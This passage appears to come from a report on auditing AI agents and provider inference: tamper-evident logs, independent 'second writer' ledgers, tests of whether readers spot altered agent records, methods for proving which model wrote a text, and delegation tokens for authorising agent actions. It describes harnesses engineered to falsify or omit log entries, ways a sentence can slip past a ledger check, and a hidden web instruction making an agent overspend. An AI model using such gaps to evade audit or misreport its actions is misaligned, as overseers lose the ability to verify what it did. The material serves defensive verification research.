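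Some gaps in the record are deliberate. NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its local storage fills up, to avoid delaying the agent. Under Keita and Homan's definition, by contrast, no designated action may take effect until its entry exists. An operator has to decide whether to accept possible gaps in the log or let the recorder stop the agent when necessary. For payments or deletions, the delay is probably worth it.

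*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen open-source agent frameworks that people use, most of them for coding, to see whether any kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. None did. Thirteen had no append-only log, and in the other three the harness itself wrote the log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework in which something outside the harness wrote the record. Human annotators checked other parts of the audit but not this one.

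Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding agent, and altered the harness code that writes the record to make it falsify entries. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a claim the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This is expected, because the harness hashed whatever it wrote, but it is a useful demonstration that a valid chain doesn't make a log true.

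Records also had gaps when nobody had tried to cause them. SWE-agent is a widely used coding harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 unmodified runs, GPT-5.5 made 412 tool calls, and 37 of them, spread across 19 runs, were missing from the saved records. Of the missing calls, 21 were in replies that contained multiple calls, 14 contained an argument that the harness rejects, and two remain unexplained.

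A refused call never runs, so these gaps mostly hide attempts rather than effects. They would still matter in a dispute over whether the model had tried to delete a folder. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. A reader could not have told them apart from the rest, because each looked orderly and complete.

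### Whether a careful reader can notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false record, using 115 records from five harnesses working on fourteen coding tasks. They made one change to a copy of each record by removing, rewriting or inventing a message. Readers saw either the original or the altered copy and had to say whether somebody had altered it.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
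|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85% is less impressive than it looks, because it also flagged two in five unaltered records. Before using the carefully altered records, the researchers checked that a strong model couldn't reliably tell the altered copy from the original when shown both, although a model from another company later did slightly better than chance. Readers would presumably catch clumsier changes more often.

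Omissions were even harder to detect, and neither Claude nor DeepSeek could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 and 11 of 14, respectively.

These logs are valuable for debugging. Given the record, the same three models identified the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs (in the order of the table), compared with 17% or less from the final code alone. But all three overestimated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An investigator who asks a model to review a log should therefore not also rely on that model to judge which parts of the log to trust.

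### Why a party's own log cannot prove that nothing is missing

Zhao gives a short proof that explains these failures. Take the bank's claim that a credit officer confirmed every refusal it emailed in March. Suppose that the bank writes and signs its own log, and that it may leave events out but never invents any. An auditor wants a sound rule, meaning one that returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false. Now consider two possible histories:

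- In World 1, the bank emails 411 refusals. An officer confirmed each of them, and the bank logs everything.
- In World 2, the bank emails the same 411 refusals and one more that nobody reviewed. It logs the 411 and leaves out the extra one.

The log, its hashes and its signatures are identical in both worlds, so a rule that uses only this log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in World 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in World 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

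The argument holds whatever the bank's log contains, because one can imagine a history with an additional breach that the bank never logged. Zhao concludes, in the coverage corollary, that no sound rule can return "supported" if somebody could add a breach to the history without changing any independent record. In the completeness corollary, Zhao adds that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the bank's entries make no difference, because the missing event was never among the entries that the bank hashed, signed or sent to be anchored.

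Assuming the bank invents nothing is generous, given what happened with aider. Without that assumption, the auditor would only have more histories she cannot tell apart, so the conclusion still holds.

The proof fails if every breach would leave a trace in a record that the bank doesn't control. For example, if all the bank's emails go through an outside company, that company's delivery log lists 411 refusals in World 1 and 412 in World 2. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since an employee could send a refusal from a private account. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, another approach in which secure hardware proves to outsiders that every action went through unmodified recording software.

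The proof holds however capable the reader is, because reading the log can't reveal an omission that left no trace in it.

### Adding a second writer

A second writer is a party outside the audited party's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Dai and colleagues built an approximation of one. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they kept a separate ledger, inaccessible to the harness, at those two points. It recorded every request and reply, every process that started and every file that changed. A script then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Entries missing from the harness's record were omissions, and entries found only in that record were fabrications or rewrites.

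In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed all the comparison rules before running three harnesses 84 times with GPT-5.5. The script reported 64 of 66 alterations:

- all 19 fabrications
- 16 of 17 rewrites
- 29 of 30 omissions

The script flagged none of the 84 clean records as containing something that never happened. Its search for omissions correctly reported 15 of them, because SWE-agent had dropped calls. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different task, the script flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

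The script did less well in an earlier test. It found 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions listed in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. These false alarms fell to 1 after the researchers looked at the records and added exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. An operator who tries this on a new log format can expect false alarms at first.

The researchers also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and had it try to add one false passage to a record without the check detecting it. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence had ever occurred. The researchers then changed one line so that each genuine sentence could count only once, and the new version caught all 50 attempts in a second round.

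A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its record, and the ledger then contains that false information too. The researchers built a harness that changed failed tests to passes before the model saw the results. Tests failed in 11 runs, and the ledger exposed the change in all 11 because it had separately recorded each test process's exit code. The ledger holds only the exit code for the last tool output of a run, since the harness never sends that output back to the model. Somebody could therefore rewrite the rest of that output undetected.

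The ledger's most important weakness in a dispute is that the operator runs it. It is outside the harness but inside the company, so if the company is the suspect, the ledger is not really a second writer. The model's provider is a better candidate because it may store its own copy of each call. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. For two other harnesses, however, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The researchers fetched the 708 copies within a day, so an auditor a year later shouldn't assume that they still exist. The copies also show only what passed between harness and model, not which files the agent deleted.

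An independent log also needs enough detail to show who acted. In Zhao's worked case, an agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, while the mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could probably have told which of these happened. It is worth checking that the gateway records this when signing the contract with the email company, because it is too late after a complaint.

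### Receipts signed by the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes to make second writers of the services that an agent calls. The protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an authorisation token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so the agent cannot substitute another key.
2. The service checks the token, then carries out or refuses the request.
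3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs it with its own key.
4. The service submits the receipt to a public log built as a Merkle tree, and the log returns a proof that the receipt is in it.
5. The owner later searches the log for the hash of the token, checks the proofs and signatures, and decrypts the receipts.

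Neither the agent nor the company that runs it can forge a receipt, because the service holds the signing key. Each receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop, the service needed about 0.45 milliseconds to create one and the owner about 0.28 to check it, not counting the time to submit it over the network. Someone who steals a service's key can put a false date in a receipt but can't change the time at which the log received it, so Sello uses the log's time to decide whether the key was still valid.

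In the loan case, the credit bureau could sign a receipt like this for each report it supplied. If the bank kept the report and its hash matched the receipt, the bureau could not later deny having reported a missed payment.

Figuera acknowledges that the protocol has serious limits. It records nothing when an agent uses a service that issues no receipts, or when an agent deletes files on its own machine without calling any service. In both cases the owner sees an empty log, the same as if the agent had been idle. A service can also collude with the agent's operator and sign receipts for events that never took place. Receipts from other services involved in the same transaction might expose this, but the protocol doesn't guarantee it.

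The public log can also leave receipts out of its answer. If it holds twenty receipts and returns ten, each of the ten passes every check, so the checks don't reveal that the others are missing. The owner can reduce this risk by downloading the whole log, by having services submit each receipt to several logs, or by using a log that signs a statement that its answer is complete. Sello's first version doesn't include such a statement.

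Adoption is the largest obstacle. Figuera puts adoption at zero in 2026 and concedes that no service currently has a reason to take part. Regulators could require receipts, payment systems could refuse to settle without them, or customers could pay more for services that issue them, but none of this has happened. A service that signs receipts also gives up its ability to deny what it received, so its lawyers may well object.

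### Choosing by who might dispute the record

The right protection depends on who is likely to challenge the record and whom they already trust. The first three rows below follow Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison of anchoring methods, and the other two concern completeness.

| Who might dispute the record | What to use | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own auditors, who suspect an employee | A hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite | The bank |
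| A known partner, such as the model's provider | Anchors with a timestamping company or public log named in the contract | That company or log |
| A stranger who agreed to nothing in advance | Anchors on a public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation |
| Anyone who says that events are missing | A second writer's record, compared with the log in both directions | The second writer |
| An agent's owner who distrusts the company running it | Signed receipts, from services that issue them | Those services and the public log |

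Blockchains are needed less often than their advocates suggest. The woman did not agree to a neutral party in advance, but if her lawyer and the court accept an established timestamping company, the bank gains little by using a blockchain. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies in different countries let their agents deal with each other and have never agreed on a neutral party.

Most operators will gain more from an agreement with a second writer than from spending more on cryptography. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely comparing its record with the operator's own, before any dispute arises. In the loan case, the email company already records which refusals went out, and the credit bureau records which reports it supplied. The bank mainly needs contracts that require both to keep those records for as long as the bank keeps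 its own, and to give them to an auditor on request.

Some events are normally recorded by only one party. The officer's note that the income figure looked wrong never left the bank, so no outside company would notice if the software failed to log it. The bank could have the officer's computer send a hash of each note to a timestamping company as she saves it, but the bank controls that computer too. If the note is missing, the woman's lawyer may have to ask the officer.

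## Proving which model produced an output

An unaltered log can still contain the wrong model name, because the company that runs the model usually also supplies the name. The bank's record may include a hash of the weights, but the hash only identifies a file and doesn't prove that the file produced the output.

An auditor can check whether the credit model produced a score by running the recorded input through the stored weights again. One matching score could be a coincidence, but if she reproduces the scores of several hundred applicants, the provider can't plausibly claim that the bank was running a competitor's product.

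Language models are harder to check. Suppose the bank also pays a provider to run a language model that drafts its refusal letters, and the woman's letter mentions two missed payments that never happened. The provider says its model didn't write this, and that the bank must have used an older version, changed a setting or edited the draft. The bank suspects that the provider advertised one model and ran a cheaper one. A common way to save money is quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits (4 instead of 16, for example) and slightly changes the model's answers.

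Customers have some reason to be suspicious. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies hosting the Kimi K2 model, in which some hosts' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely words out of the model's answers for weeks, so that replies to English prompts sometimes contained Thai or Chinese characters. A provider with a bug like this might deny in good faith that anything was wrong.

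### Why a second run may give a different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest logit. The same prompt can still produce different text, even though this method involves no deliberate randomness. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt through a large Qwen3 model gave 80 distinct outputs.

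The cause is rounding. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give a small example with 16-bit numbers. The largest number in this format is 65,504, and near that size the format has room only for multiples of 32. The order of addition then changes the answer:

(65,504 + (−65,504)) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

65,504 + (−65,504 + 1) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

If the computer adds the 1 to −65,504 first, it gets −65,503, which the format cannot represent, and rounds it back to −65,504. The errors in a real model are usually far smaller, but they matter when two tokens have nearly equal logits. If an error makes the software pick "debts" instead of "income", the model generates the rest of its output based on a different word.

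The order of addition depends partly on the chip. Badash and colleagues fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's GPUs and found that the A100's generation adds eight products to a running total and then the next eight, while the newer H100's generation adds all sixteen at once. The order also depends on the software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that switching from one version of NVIDIA's software to another changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

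Batch size can also affect the output. A server handles several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch affects which routine the software selects for multiplying matrices. The wording of the woman's letter may therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time. In Cankaya's experiments, the number and length of the other requests made a difference, but their content never did.

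So if the bank's expert reruns the prompt and gets a different letter, this doesn't prove that the provider swapped models. The provider can blame rounding even if it did swap them, and it has no easy way to clear itself if it didn't.

### Checking the words against a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, tolerates small rounding differences but leaves the provider very little else to hide behind. It relies on the provider and the verifier using the same seed for the model's random choices, and works as follows:

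1. For each token *i* in the vocabulary, the provider's model computes a logit *ℓ*ᵢ.
2. The provider's software uses the seed to draw a random number *g*ᵢ for each token from the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ. *T* is the temperature setting. This procedure, Gumbel-max sampling, selects each token with exactly the probability that the model gives it.
3. The verifier, who has the same weights and seed, feeds the prompt and the provider's finished text into her own copy of the model. A single pass gives her the logits at every position, which is faster than writing the text again.
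4. She draws the same random numbers from the seed and works out which token, *t̂*, she would have picked at each position.
5. She compares it with the provider's token, *t*\*, by computing the score

*δ* = (*ℓ*[*t̂*] + *T* · *g*[*t̂*]) − (*ℓ*[*t*\*] + *T* · *g*[*t*\*])

If the tokens are the same, the score is zero. Suppose that at one position in the letter, with *T* = 1, the verifier gets these values:

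| Token | Logit | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| debts | 4.6 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| income | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.4 |
| postcode | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

She would have picked "debts". If the provider's text has "income", the score is 0.1, and a rounding error could easily explain the difference. If it has "postcode", the score is 4.3, and rounding is a much less likely explanation. Because she feeds in the provider's text instead of her own, one mismatch doesn't invalidate the comparisons at later positions.

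The verifier caps very large scores so that a single outlier token cannot determine the result, then averages the scores over many tokens. She flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold *τ*. To set *τ*, she first runs the model honestly on trusted machines and measures how large the average gets from rounding alone.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, generating about a million tokens in each of nine configurations per model. When the provider was honest, over 98% of its tokens exactly matched the verifier's. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a 4-bit model from the original with an AUC above 0.999. AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Here it covers only false-alarm rates up to 1%.

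Subtler changes take more text to detect. When the provider compressed only the model's working memory of the conversation to 8 bits, the verifier typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In cases like this, more than 95% of the tokens often match what the correct model would have produced, so any one letter may contain no evidence of the change. The bank would have to check a month's letters together. It could then show that the provider had been running the wrong configuration, but not that the configuration caused the false sentence.

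Mismatched hardware also weakens the test. When the baseline for the 30-billion-weight model included honest runs from several types of GPU, the basic score did not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0. It did on matching hardware, and a score that gave more weight to rare large deviations also helped. One widely used inference program differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit compression did, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of the main baseline. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore partly decides what counts as a breach, so the contract should specify which hardware and software are acceptable.

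The contract should also prevent the provider from choosing the seed freely, since it could otherwise try thousands of seeds until one gave the text it wanted. The provider should sign each response, because a match doesn't show whose computer ran the model. Anyone with the same weights and seed could have produced the same letter.

### Fingerprints of internal values

Words are a coarse signal, because a compressed model often picks the same word as the original. Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the values a model computes on the way to its answer. Each token has a list of at least 4,096 activations. The provider and the verifier multiply their lists, a and â, by the same random matrix *P*, which shrinks each list to a few numbers. The verifier then computes the distance between the results, ‖*P*a − *P*â‖. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit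 quantization with an AUC above 0.999. The provider has to modify its software to save these results, but it doesn't have to share a seed.

The fingerprints prove that somebody ran this model over the text, but not that the model wrote it. An employee of the provider could write the false sentence himself, feed the finished letter into the correct model and save the activations, and the fingerprints would match. Token-DiFR would probably catch the employee, because his words would not match those the model generates with the seed.

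Fingerprints are still useful against a provider that is trying to save money. A provider that served a cheaper model would still have to run the expensive one to produce valid fingerprints, so it would save nothing.

### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya goes further and tries to eliminate the rounding excuse. He argues that most of the apparent randomness in GPU inference is deterministic and depends on details that operators do not record. With unmodified versions of two popular inference programs, repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different physical cards, as long as the GPU model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size stayed the same.

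Most of these facts stay the same for weeks, but the batch size can change at every token. Logging it adds one whole number per step to a record that should already include the software versions. A server that processes new prompts and generates answers in the same batch must also log the length of each request. With these records, the provider can no longer attribute a mismatch to rounding. Cankaya recommends that the provider also store a hash of some activations from the last layer, so that the verifier can compare more than the text. The verifier also needs the seed and temperature, because a match in the activations alone again proves only that the text could be reconstructed.

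The exception is atomic operations, which some GPU programs use to let many threads add to the same number in memory, each as soon as it is ready. The order of the additions changes unpredictably from run to run, so logging the settings does not make such a run repeatable. Cankaya found these operations in certain routines that unpack integer-quantized weights. One quantized version of Qwen3 8B gave repeatable results with a routine called Marlin, but not with the one the software uses when Marlin is off. Such routines are rare in current inference software, and the bank can ask the provider to avoid them.

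A verifier without the same GPU can imitate its rounding on an ordinary processor. Cankaya's emulator reproduced the internal values that four types of NVIDIA GPU had computed for Qwen3 4B, with no differences among 71 million values in the most complex part of the test. It doesn't yet cover other manufacturers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models. Badash and colleagues independently reproduced NVIDIA's matrix multiplication on a processor, and all 100,000 random multiplications matched, but they did not assemble the multiplications into a complete model.

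Emulation is slow, so a verifier would normally check a random sample. If a provider misreports a fraction *p* of its outputs, the chance that *k* checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.1% and *k* = 3,200, this is about 96%, however many outputs the provider produces. Sampling suits a regulator who wants to know whether a provider cheats, but the bank has to recompute the woman's particular letter, which is possible only if somebody kept the logs.

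*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a commercial service that promises repeatable inference. In 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, every output matched, but between an A100 and an H100 the match rate was 0%. This differs from Token-DiFR's 98% mainly because the researchers hashed the logits along with the text. Differences of about one part in ten million in the logits are enough to change the hash, so two outputs can fail to match even when their text is identical.

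EigenAI requires the same type of GPU for the original run and the check. It also replaces some standard routines with its own, which run at 95–98% of the usual speed, so that batch size doesn't affect the output. The operator signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output, and puts down a deposit. Anyone can challenge the result during a fixed period, and if a committee reruns the request and gets different bytes, the operator loses the deposit. An applicant who complains months later may be too late to challenge the result, but the signed receipt is still useful if somebody has kept the request and the software.

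### Proving the computation without revealing the weights

All these checks require the weights, which a company with a secret model won't hand over. The company can use a zero-knowledge proof instead. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that it cannot later match to different weights. With each output, it then supplies a proof that the committed weights, run on a given input, produce that output. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything about the weights.

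*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) builds such a proof for a language model, which is a series of layers that each take the previous layer's output as input. It proves each layer separately and links the proofs through commitments to the values passed between layers, so the provider cannot substitute a layer from another model. The provider still sees the prompt.

The proof links an output to a commitment, but it doesn't show which product the commitment belongs to. Anyone can check this for a public model by recomputing the commitment from the weights, if the scheme allows it. If the weights are secret, someone the bank trusts has to confirm that the commitment belongs to the model the bank approved.

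The proof also requires exact arithmetic, so these systems convert the model to whole numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top-ranked token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The provider must serve the integer version, because otherwise its proof would describe a text that the bank never received.

Published figures for how long these proofs take seem to differ widely. Much of the confusion concerns zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, which is 803 seconds multiplied by 2,000. But Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that the 803 seconds covered a pass over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. A finished text needs only one pass, so proving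 it would take about 13 minutes. The 18 days would apply only if the provider made a separate full-length proof for every new token.

Even a correct time per token can mislead, because much of the proving time doesn't depend on the number of tokens. In tests reported in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied the proving time by only about 1.8.

The other source of confusion is that some fast protocols prove less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, while the paper's own protocol, which gives a weaker guarantee, took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the model's activations. The zkLLM time is unsurprisingly lower than 803 seconds, since the model is about half the size and the hardware was different.

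In Anchuri and colleagues' protocol, the provider commits to all the activations in a Merkle tree. The verifier picks a random value in the output, checks that it follows from the values feeding into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check back to the input. A provider that ran a substantially different model should fail somewhere along the path. The researchers tried to forge activations by optimisation, and none of 3.5 million test paths came close to passing, but this does not prove that forgery is impossible. The protocol also reveals some of the model's internal values.

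Full proofs have become much cheaper as well:

| System | What it ran on | Reported cost | What the proof provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13-billion-weight model, 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | A full proof of one pass, with hidden weights |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | Random checks, with some values revealed |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, or 6.4 cents | A full proof of the text, including the choice of tokens, without hidden weights |
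| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens at a time | About 111 tokens a second | A proof with hidden weights, which by default checks one token |

The hardware differs from row to row, so the table gives only a rough idea of relative speed. FlashProve, Anthropic's system as Solberg describes it, has an optional setting that checks every token by a looser standard, but it doesn't verify random sampling. Sable verifies sampling from a seed that the provider didn't choose, but its proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would expose a secret model's weights. Each Sable proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

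Proving which model produced a text with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text, which is too slow for a chat service but might be acceptable for refusal letters. At 6.4 cents each, proofs for the 412 refusals in March would cost about $26. The bank should ask for the proof when the letter arrives, because a provider that later denies having written the letter has no reason to produce a proof.

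### Relying on attested hardware

Trusted hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. In remote attestation, the chip signs a statement containing a hash of the software it has loaded. The bank checks the signature against the chip maker's key and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

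The statement identifies the software but may not identify the weights. If the software loads the weights from a separate file, it has to check their hash, or the provider could change the model without changing the attested program. Each letter also needs a signature from a key that exists only inside the protected area. Without that signature, the provider could show a genuine attestation for one machine and send the bank a letter from another.

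EigenAI uses attested hardware to check disputed results in private. It encrypts the stored requests and outputs, and several parties each hold part of the decryption key. They release their parts only to a machine that can attest to running the approved software. That machine decrypts the request, reruns it and compares the new output with the original byte by byte. This protects customers' data during a dispute, but everyone has to trust the chip maker and the design of the hardware's protected area. A court might need expert evidence on both.

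### Testing a service without the weights

Many customers don't have the model's weights, the seed or the provider's cooperation, but they can still test the service. In model equality testing, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to Gao and colleagues (2025), a customer collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted source and from the suspect service. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. Gao and colleagues compare the texts character by character or token by token, so the customer needs only the answers.

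The trusted set of answers can be hard to obtain, because a secret model may be available from only one company. The bank could collect several hundred answers on the day it approves the model and repeat the prompts every month. A significant difference from the original answers would show that the service had changed, but not whether the provider had replaced the model, compressed it or introduced a bug.

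Customers who have the weights but not the seed can use stronger tests. One measures how improbable the provider's tokens are, on average, under the real model. Karvonen and colleagues found that this test needs roughly 5 to 10 times as much text as Token-DiFR to detect changes such as quantization, and that a provider can defeat it by adjusting the temperature of its quantized model until the average matches what the real model would produce. Token-DiFR still detected the quantization after this adjustment.

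These statistical tests measure the service's typical behaviour, so none of them can establish which model wrote a particular response, such as the woman's letter. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the expensive model, so the bank should mix them with its ordinary requests.

### Which method answers which denial

For a bank that uses an open model, the cheapest sensible arrangement is probably to have the provider sign each response, while the bank supplies the seed and occasionally checks outputs with Token-DiFR. If the model is secret, the bank can ask the provider for attested hardware or a zero-knowledge proof, and run its own equality tests if the provider refuses both.

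| Method | Access the checker needs | Cost | Denial it can defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Weights, seed and settings | One pass over each text checked | "We ran the model we advertised", and, for a signed text of sufficient length, "our model didn't write this" |
| Activation-DiFR | Weights, and fingerprints from the provider | One pass, plus a few bytes per token | "We didn't switch to a cheaper model" |
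| Bit-exact recomputation | Weights, settings, software versions and batch sizes | A rerun on the same type of GPU, or slow emulation | "The difference is only rounding" |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment, input, output and proof | About 13 minutes for a 2,048-token text with zkLLM | "Our model didn't write this", and a customer's false claim of a swap |
| Random checks of committed activations | A commitment to the weights, and values the provider reveals | Milliseconds for the provider, and a few megabytes per proof | "We didn't run a substantially different model" |
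| Attested hardware | The signed attestation and the hash of the approved software | Close to normal inference | "Different software produced this", if a key inside the hardware signed the output |
| Model equality testing | Answers from the service and from a trusted source | Hundreds of extra requests | "Our service hasn't changed" |

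## Proving who authorised an action

Knowing which model wrote an email doesn't show who wanted it sent. The user may say the agent acted alone, and the company running the agent may answer that the user approved. Zhao analyses such a dispute in the constructed case about external emails. A firm lets an agent read the folder for one legal matter, summarise it and email documents. On 6 March 2026, the agent sends an attachment to press@example.net. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat window, under the account of a user called Alvarez. Suppose Alvarez denies approving the email.

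### How a person delegates to an agent

Giving an agent one's own password is a careless way to delegate. If Alvarez does this, the email service can't tell whether Alvarez or the agent used the account. Fisher (2026) warns against this practice in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US standards agency NIST. A Japanese news report on the post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, adds that the confusion matters most in areas such as financial transactions and medical records, where somebody will later need to know who acted.

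OAuth, the standard that most online services use for delegation, gives the agent an identity of its own. In outline:

1. The agent asks an authorisation server for permission to do something on the user's behalf.
2. The user signs in to that server and approves or refuses.
3. The server logs the approval as a grant and gives the agent a signed token that carries it.
4. The agent presents the token to the email service, which checks the signature and whether the request falls within the grant.

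A grant to "send email" proves very little about any particular email. A grant can instead name the recipient and the attachment's hash or, for a payment, the payee and the amount. If the agent changes the recipient, the request no longer matches the grant, so the service can refuse it and an auditor can find the mismatch later.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. They call this authenticated delegation. They start from the weakness of writing an agent's limits into its prompt. Someone who wants a flight could paste in a card number and a budget, but the budget then holds only if the model follows it, and a hidden instruction on a web page might cause it to overspend. If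 a booking service stores the card and enforces the spending limit itself, the limit doesn't depend on the model following it.

They also argue that the party an agent deals with needs to know the agent's limits. In their example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor and gives it a file that includes a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a recommendation without the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat at the end.

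South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. One identifies the user and another the agent. The third, the delegation token, refers to both and states what the agent may do and until when. The user signs this token, which is useful in a dispute. If only Alvarez holds the signing key, nobody else could have produced the signature, whereas a grant from a server relies on the server operator's word that Alvarez approved.

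Deciding what to sign is harder. Few people can write access rules, so South and colleagues suggest that the user describe the limits in plain English, a language model turn them into formal rules, and the user review the result. They acknowledge that the model may misread the description, that an attacker may trick it into writing a broader rule, and that the user may miss the error. They leave testing of this step to future work. If the user signs a wrong rule without noticing the error, the signature will still be good evidence that they consented to it.

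### Five states of evidence for an email

In Zhao's case, the firm's policy P-7 covers external emails with attachments. Each email must fall within a grant that names its recipient and attachment hash, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. The firm claims that all such emails the agent sent in March met the policy. The three relevant logs are those of the agent, the authorisation server, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through.

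At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, even though its task involves only one outside lawyer. Like the bank's screenshot of its settings, the configuration can't settle a claim about what happened in March.

She then gets the logs for an email called tx-19. At 10:02:11 on 4 March, the server logged Alvarez's approval of a grant for a specific recipient and attachment. At 10:02:14, the agent logged the email and named that grant. At 10:02:15, the gateway logged a delivery to the same recipient with a matching hash that it had computed itself, so this email met the policy.

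The only evidence that anyone authorised tx-23, the email to the press, is the confirmation in the chat window. The gateway confirms the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, holds no grant that covers the email. The email therefore broke P-7, which contradicts the claim about March. Alvarez may still have clicked "yes" and wanted the email sent.

The click is weaker evidence than the grant because the agent's own software recorded the click. A bug or a dishonest operator could produce the same entry without a click, or show Alvarez one recipient and send the email to another. For tx-19, a separate server prompted Alvarez to sign in and logged the approval where the agent couldn't edit it.

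Zhao turns this into a proof, the authorisation corollary, using the same method as the earlier proof about missing events. Imagine two worlds:

- In World 1, Alvarez reads the recipient's address, checks the attachment and approves.
- In World 2, nobody approves anything, and the agent's software writes the confirmation anyway.

The agent's log and the gateway's log are the same in both, so no sound rule can establish from them that a person approved the email. The corollary also covers grants that omit a value. If a grant names the recipient but not the file, there is a possible world in which Alvarez had a different file in mind.

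A breach of P-7 can be proved because the policy requires a grant, and a complete log can show that there was no grant. If P-7 had required only that "a person approves", tx-23 would have been undecidable, because no log can rule out that Alvarez approved it in some way.

In the fourth state, the agent's log for tx-31 records no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. As with the bank's lost review log, the auditor can report the loss but not a breach.

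The last state, undecidable, applies to the fourth email, which is missing from the agent's signed log. P-7 covers only emails that the agent sent, and because the account is shared, a person may have sent this one. The lack of a grant on the server, though suspicious after tx-23, therefore doesn't establish that P-7 was violated.

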